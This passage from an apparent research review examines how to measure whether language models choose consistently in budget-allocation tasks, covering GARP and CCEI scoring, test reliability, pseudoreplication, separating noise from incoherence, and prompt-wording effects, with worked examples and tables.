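The battery had plenty of statistical power, since more than 99.9 percent of synthetic participants built from the real answers failed it. It could easily distinguish people from random choosers, but not from each other. Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low reliability mainly to small differences between people rather than to large measurement errors.

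The CCEI's sensitivity to a single bad answer adds to the problem. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* compared people's scores on two parts of an experiment and found a correlation of −0.03 for the CCEI, which indicates no reliability. Low variation between people did not explain this result. The Houtman-Maks index (0.30) and the minimum cost index (0.35) had higher but still poor reliability, perhaps because one outlier affects them less.

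Language models score even closer to the maximum, and two of those that Wang, Yao and colleagues tested averaged 1.000 in the risk tasks. If one model passes 98 percent of runs and another passes 99 percent, each needs almost 1,200 runs for the difference between them to be twice its standard error.

Reliability also depends on which models are compared. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning, reports an ICC of 0.949 across 20 random seeds. Its eight models range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.1, and their large differences in ability probably explain much of that figure. Including a very weak model could likewise raise the reliability of a budget test. If ten models average 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and runs have a standard deviation of 0.02, the single-run reliability is 0.2. Adding one model that answers at random and scores 0.72 raises it to about 0.94, even though the ten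 original models are just as hard to rank as before.

Low reliability doesn't undermine the claim that a model is consistent. If every run of every model scores 1, the scores are good evidence that all the models pass this battery, but they don't show which model is best. Ranking them requires a harder battery, with more budgets or more similar prices.

Models with the same consistency score may still spend their points differently. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* includes a test that could detect this. A program learns from four of the five runs which answers belong to which model, then tries to identify the models behind the fifth run. If this worked with spending shares from a budget test, it would show that the models have recognisably different preferences.

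### Why 100 runs are not 100 subjects

Chen and colleagues used a statistical test for two independent groups to compare 100 runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a sample of people. The people were different individuals, so their scores provide some evidence about Americans in general. The runs all came from one model with one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They support the claim that GPT-3.5 Turbo, with these prompts, was more consistent than the average person, but adding more runs would not extend that claim to language models in general.

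Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls the mistake *pseudoreplication*: treating dependent observations as independent, which makes results look more certain than they are. A small calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose a researcher runs ten models 100 times each to estimate the average score of models of that kind. If the single-run reliability is 0.2, the 1,000 runs are worth

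1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 48

independent observations. Running each model a million times would only raise this to 50, because the sample would still contain ten models. And even ten may be too many to count, if several share training data or descend from the same base model.

The simplest remedy is to average each model's runs and treat the average as one observation. Lin also recommends multilevel models, which together estimate the variation between models and the variation between runs. Lin warns that standard corrections are unreliable when there are only a few models.

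The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. For a claim about one model on one form of the test, the unit is the run, provided that each run is a separate draw. A hundred runs at temperature 0 with identical prices may produce nearly identical answers. For a claim about how the model chooses under any reasonable wording, the unit is the form, so a study that used only one form has a sample size of one.

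### What a report must state

Lin's checklist for studies of language models covers most of what a reader would need to repeat a budget-set test or judge its reliability. Adapted to this kind of test, it comes to:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version and the dates of the queries |
| Settings | Temperature and any other sampling settings, including how much reasoning the model could do before answering |
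| Sessions | Whether tasks shared a conversation, and in what order they appeared |
| Runs | How many per form, whether each had new prices, and how the experimenter decided when to stop |
| Forms | The full text of each one, including any that the experimenter tried and dropped |
| Intervals | The range of uncertainty around each score, and whether it covers runs, prices, forms or models |
| Exclusions | How many answers were invalid, for what reason, and what happened to the rest of the run |

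The stopping rule matters because an experimenter who keeps adding runs until two models differ will sometimes find a difference by luck. Dropped forms matter because the best score out of ten forms will usually overstate the model's coherence. Publishing the raw answers lets other researchers apply a different index or a different rule for invalid answers.

If 92 of 100 runs pass, the 95 percent interval for the pass rate is about 85 to 96 percent, but this only covers variation between runs with the same prices. To cover variation in prices as well, one can draw new prices for additional runs, which is inexpensive with a language model. *Language Non-Invariance* got an interval by resampling the items of its political test, but this method would not suit a budget test. Resampling 25 budget tasks with replacement leaves only about 16 different ones on average, and so about 120 pairs of different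 tasks instead of 300. The resampled batteries would therefore be easier to pass than the original, and the interval would be too high.

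## How to tell noise from incoherence

A model can fail GARP because it has no stable preference, or because random errors make its choices contradict each other even though its preference is stable. A single failed run looks much the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires replicates and an assumption about what the errors are like.

### How random error causes violations

In one pair of tasks, meat costs 1 point and tomatoes cost 2, and then the prices swap. As the power calculation showed, the model's choices violate GARP only if it spends more than two thirds of its points on the more expensive food in both tasks. We call this *overspending*.

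Suppose the model prefers to split its points in half, but each answer includes an independent, normally distributed error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 (10 points), the model overspends in 4.8 percent of its answers, so the pair fails with probability 0.048², or about 0.002. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it overspends in 20 percent of its answers and the pair fails with probability 0.04.

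These figures depend on the preference as well as the error. A model that prefers equal quantities of both foods spends exactly two thirds of its points on the more expensive one. Even a tiny error then pushes half its answers above that share, and the pair fails a quarter of the time. The failures are slight, with an average CCEI of 0.993 if the standard deviation is 0.01. But a model that spends only 20 percent on the more expensive food would almost never fail, even with a standard deviation of 0.1. So pass rates are a poor measure of how noisy a model's answers are.

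Longer batteries also make the same noise look worse. A new task can add cycles but can't remove any, and the last cycle to break sets the CCEI, so the score can fall but never rise. The table shows what happens to the half-and-half model when the tasks divide evenly between the two sets of prices:

| Tasks in total | Runs that fail, error of 0.1 | Runs that fail, error of 0.2 | Median CCEI, error of 0.2 |
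|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 4% | 1 |
| 10 | 5% | 46% | 1 |
| 24 | 20% | 87% | 0.86 |
| 50 | 50% | 99% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 83% | over 99.9% | 0.66 |

The model's preference and its errors are the same in every row. Dembo (2019), in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, proves a general version of this result. If errors are independent and sometimes fall where they can cause a contradiction, the probability of passing falls to zero as the number of budgets grows, however small the errors are. The CCEI approaches a limit that depends on how far errors can move a choice, not on how often they happen. In the two-price example that limit is 0.5, the score for spending everything on the more expensive food in both tasks. A model that makes this error once in a thousand answers will eventually get the same score as one that makes it in every other answer.

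### A model that switches between two preferences

A model might have two preference states. In its tomato state it spends 10 percent of its points on meat, whatever the prices, and in its meat state it spends 90 percent. Each state is coherent, since each maximises its own utility function. But if every task opens a fresh context and the two states are equally likely, in a quarter of runs the model will answer the first task in its tomato state and the second in its meat state. It then spends 90 percent of its points on the more expensive food both times, and the CCEI for the pair is 0.65.

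The model's average answer hides this behavior. The model spends an average of 50 percent on meat in each task, the same as the half-and-half model, and those averages satisfy GARP. If an experimenter averaged ten replicates of each task before scoring, the pair would fail GARP only 0.3 percent of the time instead of 25 percent.

Averaging is a sensible way to reduce noise around one preference, but it also removes evidence of a second. That evidence is visible in the individual answers, which cluster at 10 and 90 points with nothing in between.

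Averaging can also create a contradiction that no single preference contains. Suppose a model is equally likely to be in either of these states:

| State | Meat costs 1, tomatoes cost 2 | Meat costs 2, tomatoes cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 meat, 50 tomatoes | 30 meat, 40 tomatoes |
| B | 40 meat, 30 tomatoes | 50 meat, 0 tomatoes |
| Average | 20 meat, 40 tomatoes | 40 meat, 20 tomatoes |

The answers in each state satisfy GARP, but their averages are the contradictory pair from the first example. Economists face the same problem when they study the average purchases of many consumers. Kitamura and Stoye (2016) note in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* that treating average demand as the choice of one rational consumer requires extra assumptions about how preferences vary.

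It is therefore better to score many batteries built from single answers, and to treat the score of the average answer as a separate result.

### How large would the errors have to be?

One way to allow for error is to find the smallest set of changes to the answers that would make them satisfy GARP, then check whether errors of that size are plausible. Hal Varian proposed a test of this kind in 1985.

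Take a failed pair in which the model spent 90 percent on the more expensive food in both tasks. Moving one of those shares to just under two thirds is enough to remove the violation, which is a change of about 0.233. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the test statistic is

(0.233/σ)².

With two independent, normally distributed errors, the sum of their squares (each divided by σ²) exceeds 5.99 only 5 percent of the time. The smallest repair can't be larger than the errors that occurred, so a statistic above 5.99 is good evidence against a single stable preference. The statistic is 21.8 if σ is 0.05, which is high enough to reject a stable preference, but only 5.4 if σ is 0.1, which is not.

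The verdict changes at a σ of about 0.095, so the test requires a good estimate of σ. Household surveys rarely record the same person facing the same prices twice, so researchers have to assume a value. With a language model, the experimenter can estimate σ from the spread of replicates, but this doesn't work if the model switches between preferences. The switching model's replicates have a standard deviation of 0.4, and errors that large could explain almost any pair of answers. The experimenter therefore also has to check whether the replicates form a single bell curve, as noise would produce, or two clusters, which suggest switching.

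Dembo lists several later tests that model the error explicitly, all assuming that it is either added to the quantities or multiplies the prices. These assumptions came from data that someone might have recorded wrongly. Software records a language model's answer exactly, so any error has to come from the choice itself.

### Finding the answers that are mistakes

Dembo assumes a different kind of error, in which the subject makes their true choice on each task with probability 1 − π and a random mistake with probability π, where π is below one half. The true choices are assumed to satisfy GARP. This assumption would suit a language model that almost always follows one rule but occasionally misreads a price.

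The method builds a network that links any two answers that contradict each other. Two true choices can never contradict each other, so at least one answer in each linked pair is a mistake. An answer with many links is therefore probably a mistake.

Echenique's shoppers, Alice and Bob, show when this method works. All five contradictions in Alice's data involve her single meat-mood choice, and no other choice is involved in more than one, so that choice stands out. Bob keeps alternating between moods, so each of his ten choices contradicts five others, and the network doesn't show which mood is the mistaken one. The method would be of little use for Bob, whose data also violate its assumption that mistakes are in the minority.

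Dembo applied the method to 47 people who had each divided money between two risky assets many times. The middle half of the group had estimated error rates between 5 and 14.5 percent. The work is a preliminary draft, and the estimate of π depends on further assumptions about how mistakes are distributed. But the method does correct a bias in the Houtman-Maks index, which counts only the smallest number of choices that must be removed to satisfy GARP. That index underestimates the number of mistakes because some mistakes don't contradict any other choice.

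Replicates directly test Dembo's assumption. If π is 0.1, about nine in ten replicates of a task should give exactly the same number of points, and the rest should be scattered. If the replicates are instead 48, 51, 53 and 49 points, the model has no single true choice that it repeats, and the bell curve describes its answers better.

A model that uses one preference 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time is harder to spot because it repeats its main answer, as a model with a 20 percent error rate would. However, its other answer would also be the same each time, whereas random errors should vary. The theory assumes that no budget set appears twice, so the experimenter should estimate π from different tasks and use the replicates only as a check.

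### Random utility

The switching model fails GARP, but arguably nothing is wrong with it, since each of its answers maximises a sensible utility function. Random utility models fit this view because they attribute variation in choices to utility functions that change from draw to draw, not to errors around a true choice. Economists mostly use them for populations, where each draw is a different consumer. *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models* (2019) notes that they have also been used to describe one individual whose utility varies.

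For the pair of meat and tomato tasks, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the model overspends in the first and second task. Kitamura and Stoye show that the choices fit a random utility model if and only if

p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1,

leaving aside answers exactly where the budget lines cross. It is easy to see why. No single utility function can overspend in both tasks, so the functions that overspend in the first and those that overspend in the second are separate groups, and their shares can't add up to more than 1. Conversely, suppose the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. Then a distribution in which 50 percent of the functions overspend only in the first task, 30 percent only in the second and 20 percent in neither would produce exactly those figures.

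The condition is very permissive:

| How the model chooses | Runs in which the pair fails | Average answers | p₁ + p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half, error of 0.1 | 0.2% | pass | 0.10 |
| Half and half, error of 0.2 | 4% | pass | 0.40 |
| Uniformly at random | 11% | pass | 0.67 |
| Switches between 10% and 90% on meat | 25% | pass | 1.00 |
| Always 80% on the more expensive food | 100% | fail | 2.00 |

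A random utility test has no power against uniformly random choice on any two-good battery, and adding more tasks wouldn't help. A consumer who always spends a fixed share of their points on meat has a coherent preference, and drawing a new share uniformly at random for each task reproduces uniformly random choice exactly. A pass therefore can't establish that a model is coherent, but the test can rule out a model whose choices are systematically perverse, such as one that tends to buy more of whatever costs more.

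In fresh contexts the answers are independent, so the pair fails with probability p₁ × p₂. Random utility requires p₁ + p₂ to be at most 1, so this product is at most 1/4. A true failure rate above 1/4 is therefore inconsistent with random utility, as well as with a single stable preference. A lower rate may or may not be consistent with random utility. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a failure rate of 18 percent, but they add up to 1.1, which is more than random utility allows.

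With more tasks, the test divides each budget set into regions, grouping bundles by which other budget sets also contain them. Only the probability that the model's choice falls in each region matters. A program lists every pattern, or combination of regions, that satisfies GARP, then checks whether some mixture of these patterns matches the model's observed frequencies. For two tasks, three of the four patterns are coherent, and for three tasks with three goods, it can be 25 of 64.

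Checking pairs of tasks isn't enough once there are three goods. If a model always gave the three answers in the earlier example with meat, tomatoes and bread, every pair of tasks would satisfy the condition, but no mixture of coherent patterns could produce them.

The number of patterns grows so fast with the number of tasks that nobody could list them all for a typical 25-task battery, so an experimenter would have to test a few tasks at a time. When Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to household data, they used at most eight budgets at a time, and their longest list had 336,467 patterns.

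The test also has to allow for sampling error, because the experimenter observes frequencies, not probabilities. Kitamura and Stoye measure the squared distance between the observed frequencies and the nearest coherent mixture, then resample the data to estimate how large that distance could be by chance. In British household data, the frequencies did not fit random utility exactly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

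Suppose a model overspends in 55 of 100 replicates of each of two tasks. The two rates add up to 1.10, which is above the limit of 1, but the standard error of this total is 0.07, so a model with a true total of 1 could produce it by chance.

Language models suit this test better than households do. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) explains that the original theory needs large samples of consumers who face the same prices and spend the same amount, which observational data never provide. Kitamura and Stoye therefore had to estimate what people would have bought at a common level of spending. With a language model, the experimenter can give every replicate the same 100 points and collect more replicates.

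The test's remaining assumption is that the distribution of preferences is stable. If the prices in a prompt influence which state the model is in, the distribution differs between tasks and the test no longer applies. Chen, Lanier and Quah suggest that even under random utility it makes sense to ask how rational a consumer is, and that a consumer whose utility function varies less is closer to the ideal. They leave open how to measure that variation.

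### Estimating utility from choice probabilities

Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster go further in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* and estimate the utility function itself. They make the model answer with a single token, such as A or B. Before it produces a token, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a *logit*. At temperature τ, the odds of choosing A over B are

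P(A)/P(B) = e^((logit of A − logit of B)/τ).

Softmax sampling uses the same formula as a common random utility model in economics, in which each option's utility is a fixed value plus a random shock from a Gumbel distribution. The logits correspond to the fixed values, and the temperature sets the size of the shocks. If a model picks A over B 80 percent of the time at temperature 1, the gap between their logits is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

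Experimenters can't see a human subject's fixed values and have to infer them from choices. With open-weight models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect, Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly. This removes sampling noise, so if the logits change when they shouldn't, the randomness of token sampling can't be the reason. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't expose the internal calculations of their leading models, so Buchanan and Foster had to estimate utility for those models from repeated choices, as they would with people.

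The experiment covered 12 models, which chose between portfolios with a stated average return and standard deviation. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, the slides for an earlier version of the work, give the assumed utility of a portfolio as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the average return, σ here is the standard deviation of the return, and β measures aversion to risk. One menu in the paper offers 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent, or 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. A chooser with this utility function takes the safer portfolio if β is above about 1.67. By varying the menus, the experimenters could estimate β for each model.

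All 12 models were risk-averse, to different degrees. They ranked portfolios consistently and nearly always rejected one that was worse in every respect, but the strength of their preferences was less stable. Adding a third portfolio that nobody should want, or moving an option within the menu, could change the relative odds of choosing the other two.

Such a change reverses the model's usual choice only when the options are close. If the gap between two logits falls from 3 to 2, the probability of the preferred option falls from 95 to 88 percent. If the gap falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability falls from 62 to 38 percent, and the model usually picks the other option. In a budget task, spending 50 points on meat is nearly as good as spending 51, so such small shifts could change the answer even in a model with a consistent ranking.

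The formula for the odds holds for any single prompt, whether or not the model has anything like preferences. Evidence for a stable utility function comes only from comparing logits across prompts. That comparison assumes one unit of utility corresponds to the same gap in logits in every prompt.

The method also requires a one-token answer, which Buchanan and Foster compare to fast, intuitive thinking in people. An ordinary budget answer contains several tokens, and a reasoning model may write hundreds more before answering. One could adapt the method by listing 11 bundles labelled A to K, but the results might not apply to open-ended answers.

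### Do the average answers fit one utility function?

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026) reports an audit that averages out noise. Matthew Ford and colleagues gave models a short description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences, then asked two kinds of question. In the first, the models had to state the most that the person would pay for an item, such as a flight. In the second, they were given two items with their prices and had to state how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive.

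The answers should agree. If a model says that someone would pay $300 for one room and $200 for another, and both cost $150, then the second room would have to become $100 cheaper. Ford and colleagues break each answer down into three parts:

answer = value implied by the best-fitting utility function + lasting discrepancy + random error.

More replicates shrink the average random error towards zero but do not change the lasting discrepancy. The audit tests whether all the discrepancies are zero.

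It used 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels. Six models answered each question 15 times in fresh contexts, which produced 27,000 answers in July 2026. Three domains with three preference descriptions each made nine groups of questions, and each group got its own utility function, with a separate value for every item. The experimenters then simulated data from the fitted function, using the observed spread of the replicates, to see how bad the fit would be if noise were the only problem. Because they tested nine groups, they required a p-value below 0.0056 in each.

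| Model | Groups that failed, out of 9 | Misfit, flights | Misfit, apartments | Misfit, hotels | Comparisons in which the two kinds of question disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% |
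| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% |

The misfit is the typical gap between an average answer and the best-fitting utility function, as a percentage of the listed prices. For flights and apartments it is small enough that it might not matter in practice. It is much larger for hotels, but the hotel questions had a different structure, so the domains aren't directly comparable. In 2 to 12.5 percent of the comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

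Qwen seems the most consistent of the six models by number of failed groups, but its misfit is the largest for flights and for hotels. In one group of apartment questions, Qwen passed with a misfit of $67 (p = 0.38), while Claude Opus 4.8 failed with a misfit of $28. This is probably because Qwen's answers varied more between replicates, so noise could account for a larger gap. If every question had the same spread, a standard deviation of about $380 between replicates would explain Qwen's $67. A noisy model can therefore pass this kind of test because its answers are too imprecise to reveal incoherence, so the size of the misfit should be reported alongside the test result.

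The audit is good evidence that random error alone doesn't explain these models' inconsistencies. But it applies a stricter standard than GARP, because it assumes that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price. Someone with a tight budget might violate this assumption and still choose coherently. The audit also had no human answers to compare with the models', and people's stated prices are known to depend on how the question is asked.

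The audit could also miss a model that switches between valuations. If a model values a room at $100 half the time and $300 the other half, its average is $200, and the audit would find nothing wrong as long as its other averages matched.

### What each method assumes

Each method draws the line between noise and incoherence in a different place, and replicates can check some of its assumptions:

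| Method | What it assumes about the variation | What replicates can check |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest repair (Varian) | Independent errors of a known size around one coherent set of choices | The size of the errors, and whether they form one cluster |
| Finding mistakes (Dembo) | Rare, random mistakes, and otherwise the same true choice | Whether one exact answer keeps recurring, and whether the exceptions differ |
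| Random utility (Kitamura and Stoye) | No errors, only utility functions drawn from the same distribution in every task | How often the model overspends in each task |
| Choice probabilities (Buchanan and Foster) | Shocks of a particular shape, on the same scale in every prompt | Whether the odds change with temperature as the formula predicts |
| Average answers (Ford and colleagues) | Independent errors that average zero | How precisely the experimenter knows each average |

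An experimenter with ten or more replicates of each task can start by plotting them. One tight cluster suggests a stable choice, and two clusters suggest switching. A flat spread suggests the model has no particular preference among those bundles, which may be harmless if they are nearly equally good. The experimenter can then score batteries made up of one answer per task and check whether their violations are about as frequent and as large as the observed spread would produce around one coherent set of choices.

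Repeating a question does not reveal an error that every replicate shares. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, described meat as the more expensive food although the prompt made it cheaper, and it might well have made the same mistake on every repeat. The replicates would then agree closely, and every method in the table would count the mistake as part of the model's preference. Detecting such an error requires asking about the same budget set in different words.

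## How wording and context change the result

Chen and colleagues reworded their budget tasks for GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that its high scores depended heavily on how they stated the prices and collected the answers.

### Restated prices and listed options

The original prompts stated how much of each good one point would buy. In a second version, Chen and colleagues stated how many points one unit cost, so a prompt that offered 0.8 kg of meat per point now priced meat at 1.25 points per kg. In a third version, they listed 11 bundles from the budget line and asked the model for the best one. Under the original wording, the average CCEI was at least 0.997 for every pair of goods. Both changes lowered it:

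| Goods | Mean CCEI, points per unit | Runs below 0.9 | Mean CCEI, 11 options | Runs below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.901 | 34% | 0.843 | 51% |
| Payments today and in a month | 0.884 | 48% | 0.908 | 32% |
| Payments to self and a stranger | 0.698 | 88% | 0.871 | 33% |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.894 | 49% | 0.780 | 55% |

When prices were restated and the model divided money with a stranger, it did no better than random choosers, which averaged about 0.72 on the original battery.

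It also responded less to prices. The correlation between relative price and relative quantity had been close to −1. With restated prices, it was −0.053 for risk, −0.116 for time, 0.267 for social and −0.499 for food. The positive correlation for social means the model tended to buy relatively more of whatever cost more. With listed options, the correlations ranged from −0.589 to −0.497.

People's scores fell too, significantly so in the risk and time tasks, but by less than the model's.

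The list itself could cause a small part of the fall with listed options. Suppose the options are 10 points apart, meat costs 1 and tomatoes cost 2, and someone cares only about the smaller of the two quantities. Their best options have 30 units of one food and at least 30 of the other. They might take 30 meat and 35 tomatoes, then 35 meat and 30 tomatoes after the prices swap. Each bundle would have cost 95 points in the other task, so this sensible chooser would get a CCEI of 0.95, which is still far above the model's averages.

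### Could a simple habit explain the falls?

Chen and colleagues conjecture that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text. Phrases about an even split are common when people divide things, so the model may have drifted towards the midpoint when the price format was unfamiliar. "All or nothing" is common when people choose from options, so the model may have drifted towards the first or last item on the list. They leave the mechanism to later work.

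Splitting points evenly every time would pass GARP, and so would always taking the first option if that option is always all meat, so neither habit alone explains the lower score. The model must have switched between habits or mixed one with something else. If it took the first option in some tasks and the last in others, regardless of price, it would often put all its points on the more expensive good. The correlations are also evidence against an even split of points, which would have produced −1.

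Alternatively, the model may have applied its old rule to the new numbers. If it divided its points in proportion to the two numbers in the prompt, it put 80 points on meat and 20 on tomatoes when the returns were 0.8 and 0.2 kg per point. With those returns restated as prices of 1.25 and 5 points per kg, the same rule would put 20 points on meat and 80 on tomatoes, which buys 16 kg of each.

Choosing equal quantities also satisfies GARP, but small errors can cause violations. In a 24-task battery that swaps prices of 1 and 2, the median CCEI is about 0.90 if the model chooses equal quantities with an error whose standard deviation is 5 points. Under the original rule, the same errors cause almost no violations because the model spends only a third of its points on the more expensive good.

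This explanation would fit the risk and time results fairly well, since equal quantities with small errors also give a correlation near zero. But it is incomplete, because it doesn't fit the social score of 0.698 or the food correlation of −0.499. The individual answers would provide more evidence than these averages.

### Roles

Chen and colleagues also told the model to act as a particular kind of decision maker: female or male, a young child or elderly, with an elementary school or a college education, and Asian or African American. None of these roles measurably changed its CCEI, its response to prices or its estimated preferences.

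They find this somewhat reassuring, because a model that chose less consistently for one group would be unfair to that group. But the result may only show that the model ignored the role. Most of the 7-year-olds in *GARP for Kids* failed a much shorter test, so a model that played a young child accurately should have become less consistent.

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports the opposite for expert roles. Wen used o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and set the role in the system instructions. Each agent divided 100 points between two products in 100 runs of 25 tasks:

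| Agent | GARP violations | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent, second version | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Wen concludes that specialisation undermines economic rationality. The CCEI scores support this, but the violation counts don't, because the biotechnology expert had fewer violations than the first basic agent.

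The figures are also hard to reconcile. Wen doesn't make clear whether the violations are failed runs or contradictions between answers. If they are failed runs, 12 biotechnology runs passed and scored 1, which contributes 0.12 of the 0.127 average. The 88 failed runs would then average less than 0.01, but with prices like those in the original experiment, even the worst possible answers score 0.1.

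A row for GPT, which Wen credits to Chen and colleagues, has the same problem. It lists 3 violations and an average CCEI of 0.873, but if 97 of 100 runs passed, the average would be at least 0.97, because each passing run scores 1. Chen and colleagues' published averages are higher still.

If the violations are contradictions between answers, the figures are at least possible. But a CCEI of 0.127 would still be very unusual, because it is far below what random choice produces. A scoring error or a misread answer format seems at least as likely to explain it as a biotechnologist's priorities, especially since the two products had nothing to do with biotechnology. The personas that Wang, Yao and colleagues tried had no such effect. The evidence that expert roles reduce consistency is therefore weak until someone repeats Wen's test and publishes the raw answers.

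### Order and gain-loss wording in newer models

Experiments from 2026 cover newer models, but none used budget sets. They show which wording effects are worth looking for in a budget test, but not how much those effects would lower a CCEI.

Option order has the clearest effect. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models two identical portfolios labelled A and B. A model with no position bias would choose each label half the time. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with a split of roughly 58 to 42. GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several others put nearly all their probability on one label.

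Choosing between identical portfolios costs nothing, but position can also affect choices between different ones. To separate position from preference, Buchanan and Foster showed each pair twice, with the labels swapped, and calculated

preference = ½ × (A's lead over B in the original order − A's lead over B in the swapped order),

where the lead is the difference between the two labels' logits. Suppose A leads by 3 in the original order and by 1 after the swap. The preference for the portfolio that started as A is then (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and the remaining 2 is a bonus for the label or position. This model would usually choose A both times, so it would pick one portfolio in the first prompt and the other in the second.

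Buchanan and Foster calculated their high transitivity scores, which ranged from 0.857 to 1, after removing the position bonus. Someone who asks a model only once, in one order, gets a choice that still includes that bonus.

The models also differed in how much adding a clearly worse third portfolio shifted the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. On Buchanan and Foster's index, 1 means no shift. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, meaning the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, a factor of about 15. Experimenters who list bundles should therefore leave out options that nobody would want.

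Order effects can also depend on how difficult the question is. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Without a deadline, its preference stayed the same when the order of the options changed. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month payment could arrive in time, but the model chose the ten-year payment in 47 to 53 percent of cases. Its choices followed the position of the options, so the near-even split did not reflect guessing or indifference. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose coherently in 95 to 100 percent of cases.

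Wording can also make one option look like the default. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) found that calling one allocation the status quo moved every tested model's choices towards it.

Gain-loss wording describes the same odds by the good outcome or the bad one, such as a 60 percent chance of success or a 40 percent chance of failure. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 240 high-stakes questions about health, money, careers and legal rights, each at four levels of probability. The models had to recommend an action, advise against it or answer "uncertain". The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4 percent of cases. The rate was 63 percent for GPT-4o mini, 33 percent for GPT-5 and 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

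Nearly all of these changes were moves into or out of "uncertain". Only 0.63 percent of cases went straight from yes to no. A budget task has no "uncertain" category because the model has to give a number of points. The effect could appear there as a small shift in how it allocates points, or not at all.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two remedies on three of the models, using conversational prompts. Stating both probabilities cut the rate of changes from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, while telling the model to look past the wording cut it only to 22.8 percent. The equivalent in a budget task would be to state the price both ways, as 0.8 kg per point and 1.25 points per kg.

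### Three explanations and how to check them

When a model's choices change with the wording, it may have misread the prices, followed a surface cue such as list order, or had different preferences in different contexts. These explanations predict different results, so an experimenter can test for each one.

An experimenter can check for misreading by asking the model to state the bundle it has just bought. If it spent 20 points on meat at 1.25 points per kg, the correct answer is 16 kg. An answer of 25 kg means that it multiplied instead of dividing. The experimenter can score the whole run again with the prices as the model read them. If the score is close to 1 with the misread prices and much lower with the real ones, the model chose consistently but misunderstood the budget set.

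A correct answer is weaker evidence, because a model may convert the price when asked but not when choosing. Stating the price in both forms in the prompt tests for this. If the score recovers, the format was probably the problem. Chen and colleagues describe comprehension questions only for their original wording, so it is unclear whether GPT-3.5 Turbo understood the restated prices.

Swapping the order and the labels separately, while keeping the goods and prices the same, shows how much each surface cue affects the choice. If the model spends 70 points on meat when meat comes first and 40 when it comes second, the average is 55 and position shifts spending by 15 points in either direction. When the options are listed bundles, shuffling the list is more informative than reversing it because shuffling separates a habit of choosing the first or last option from a preference for extreme bundles.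 In a list that runs along the budget line, the two look the same, since the first and last options are the all-meat and all-tomato bundles.

If the model has a different preference in each context, its choices should satisfy GARP within each one and fail only when the experimenter pools them across contexts. Context-dependent preferences can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's low scores, because Chen and colleagues scored each wording separately. If stating prices in points per unit had only given the model a new, stable preference, its CCEI under that wording would still have been 1.

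A model can pass within each wording without having context-dependent preferences. For example, a model that always puts 90 points on the first food in the prompt passes as long as the order never changes. It makes sense to rule out misreading and surface cues before attributing different preferences to a model.

### Scoring two wordings together

To find a conflict between two wordings, researchers can run the battery once in each wording, with every task in a fresh context and the same prices in both runs, then pool all 50 answers and score them as a single battery.

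One model spends 90 of its 100 points on whichever food is listed first. In wording A, which lists meat first, it buys 45 meat and 10 tomatoes when meat costs 2 points and tomatoes cost 1. In wording B, which lists tomatoes first, it buys 10 meat and 45 tomatoes when those prices are swapped. Each wording has a CCEI of 1 on its own, but the pooled CCEI is 0.65 because each bundle would have cost only 65 points at the other task's prices.

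A low pooled score isn't enough to show a conflict, because more answers mean more chances for random error to cause a violation. The control is to pool two runs of the same wording, which has the same number of answers. The table gives median scores for three imaginary models on 24-task runs that swap prices of 1 and 2:

| How the model chooses | Two runs of A | Two runs of B | One run of each |
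|---|---|---|---|
| Half the points on each food, with errors of 20 points in both wordings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| The same, but with errors only in wording B | 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 90 points on the first food in the prompt, without errors | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

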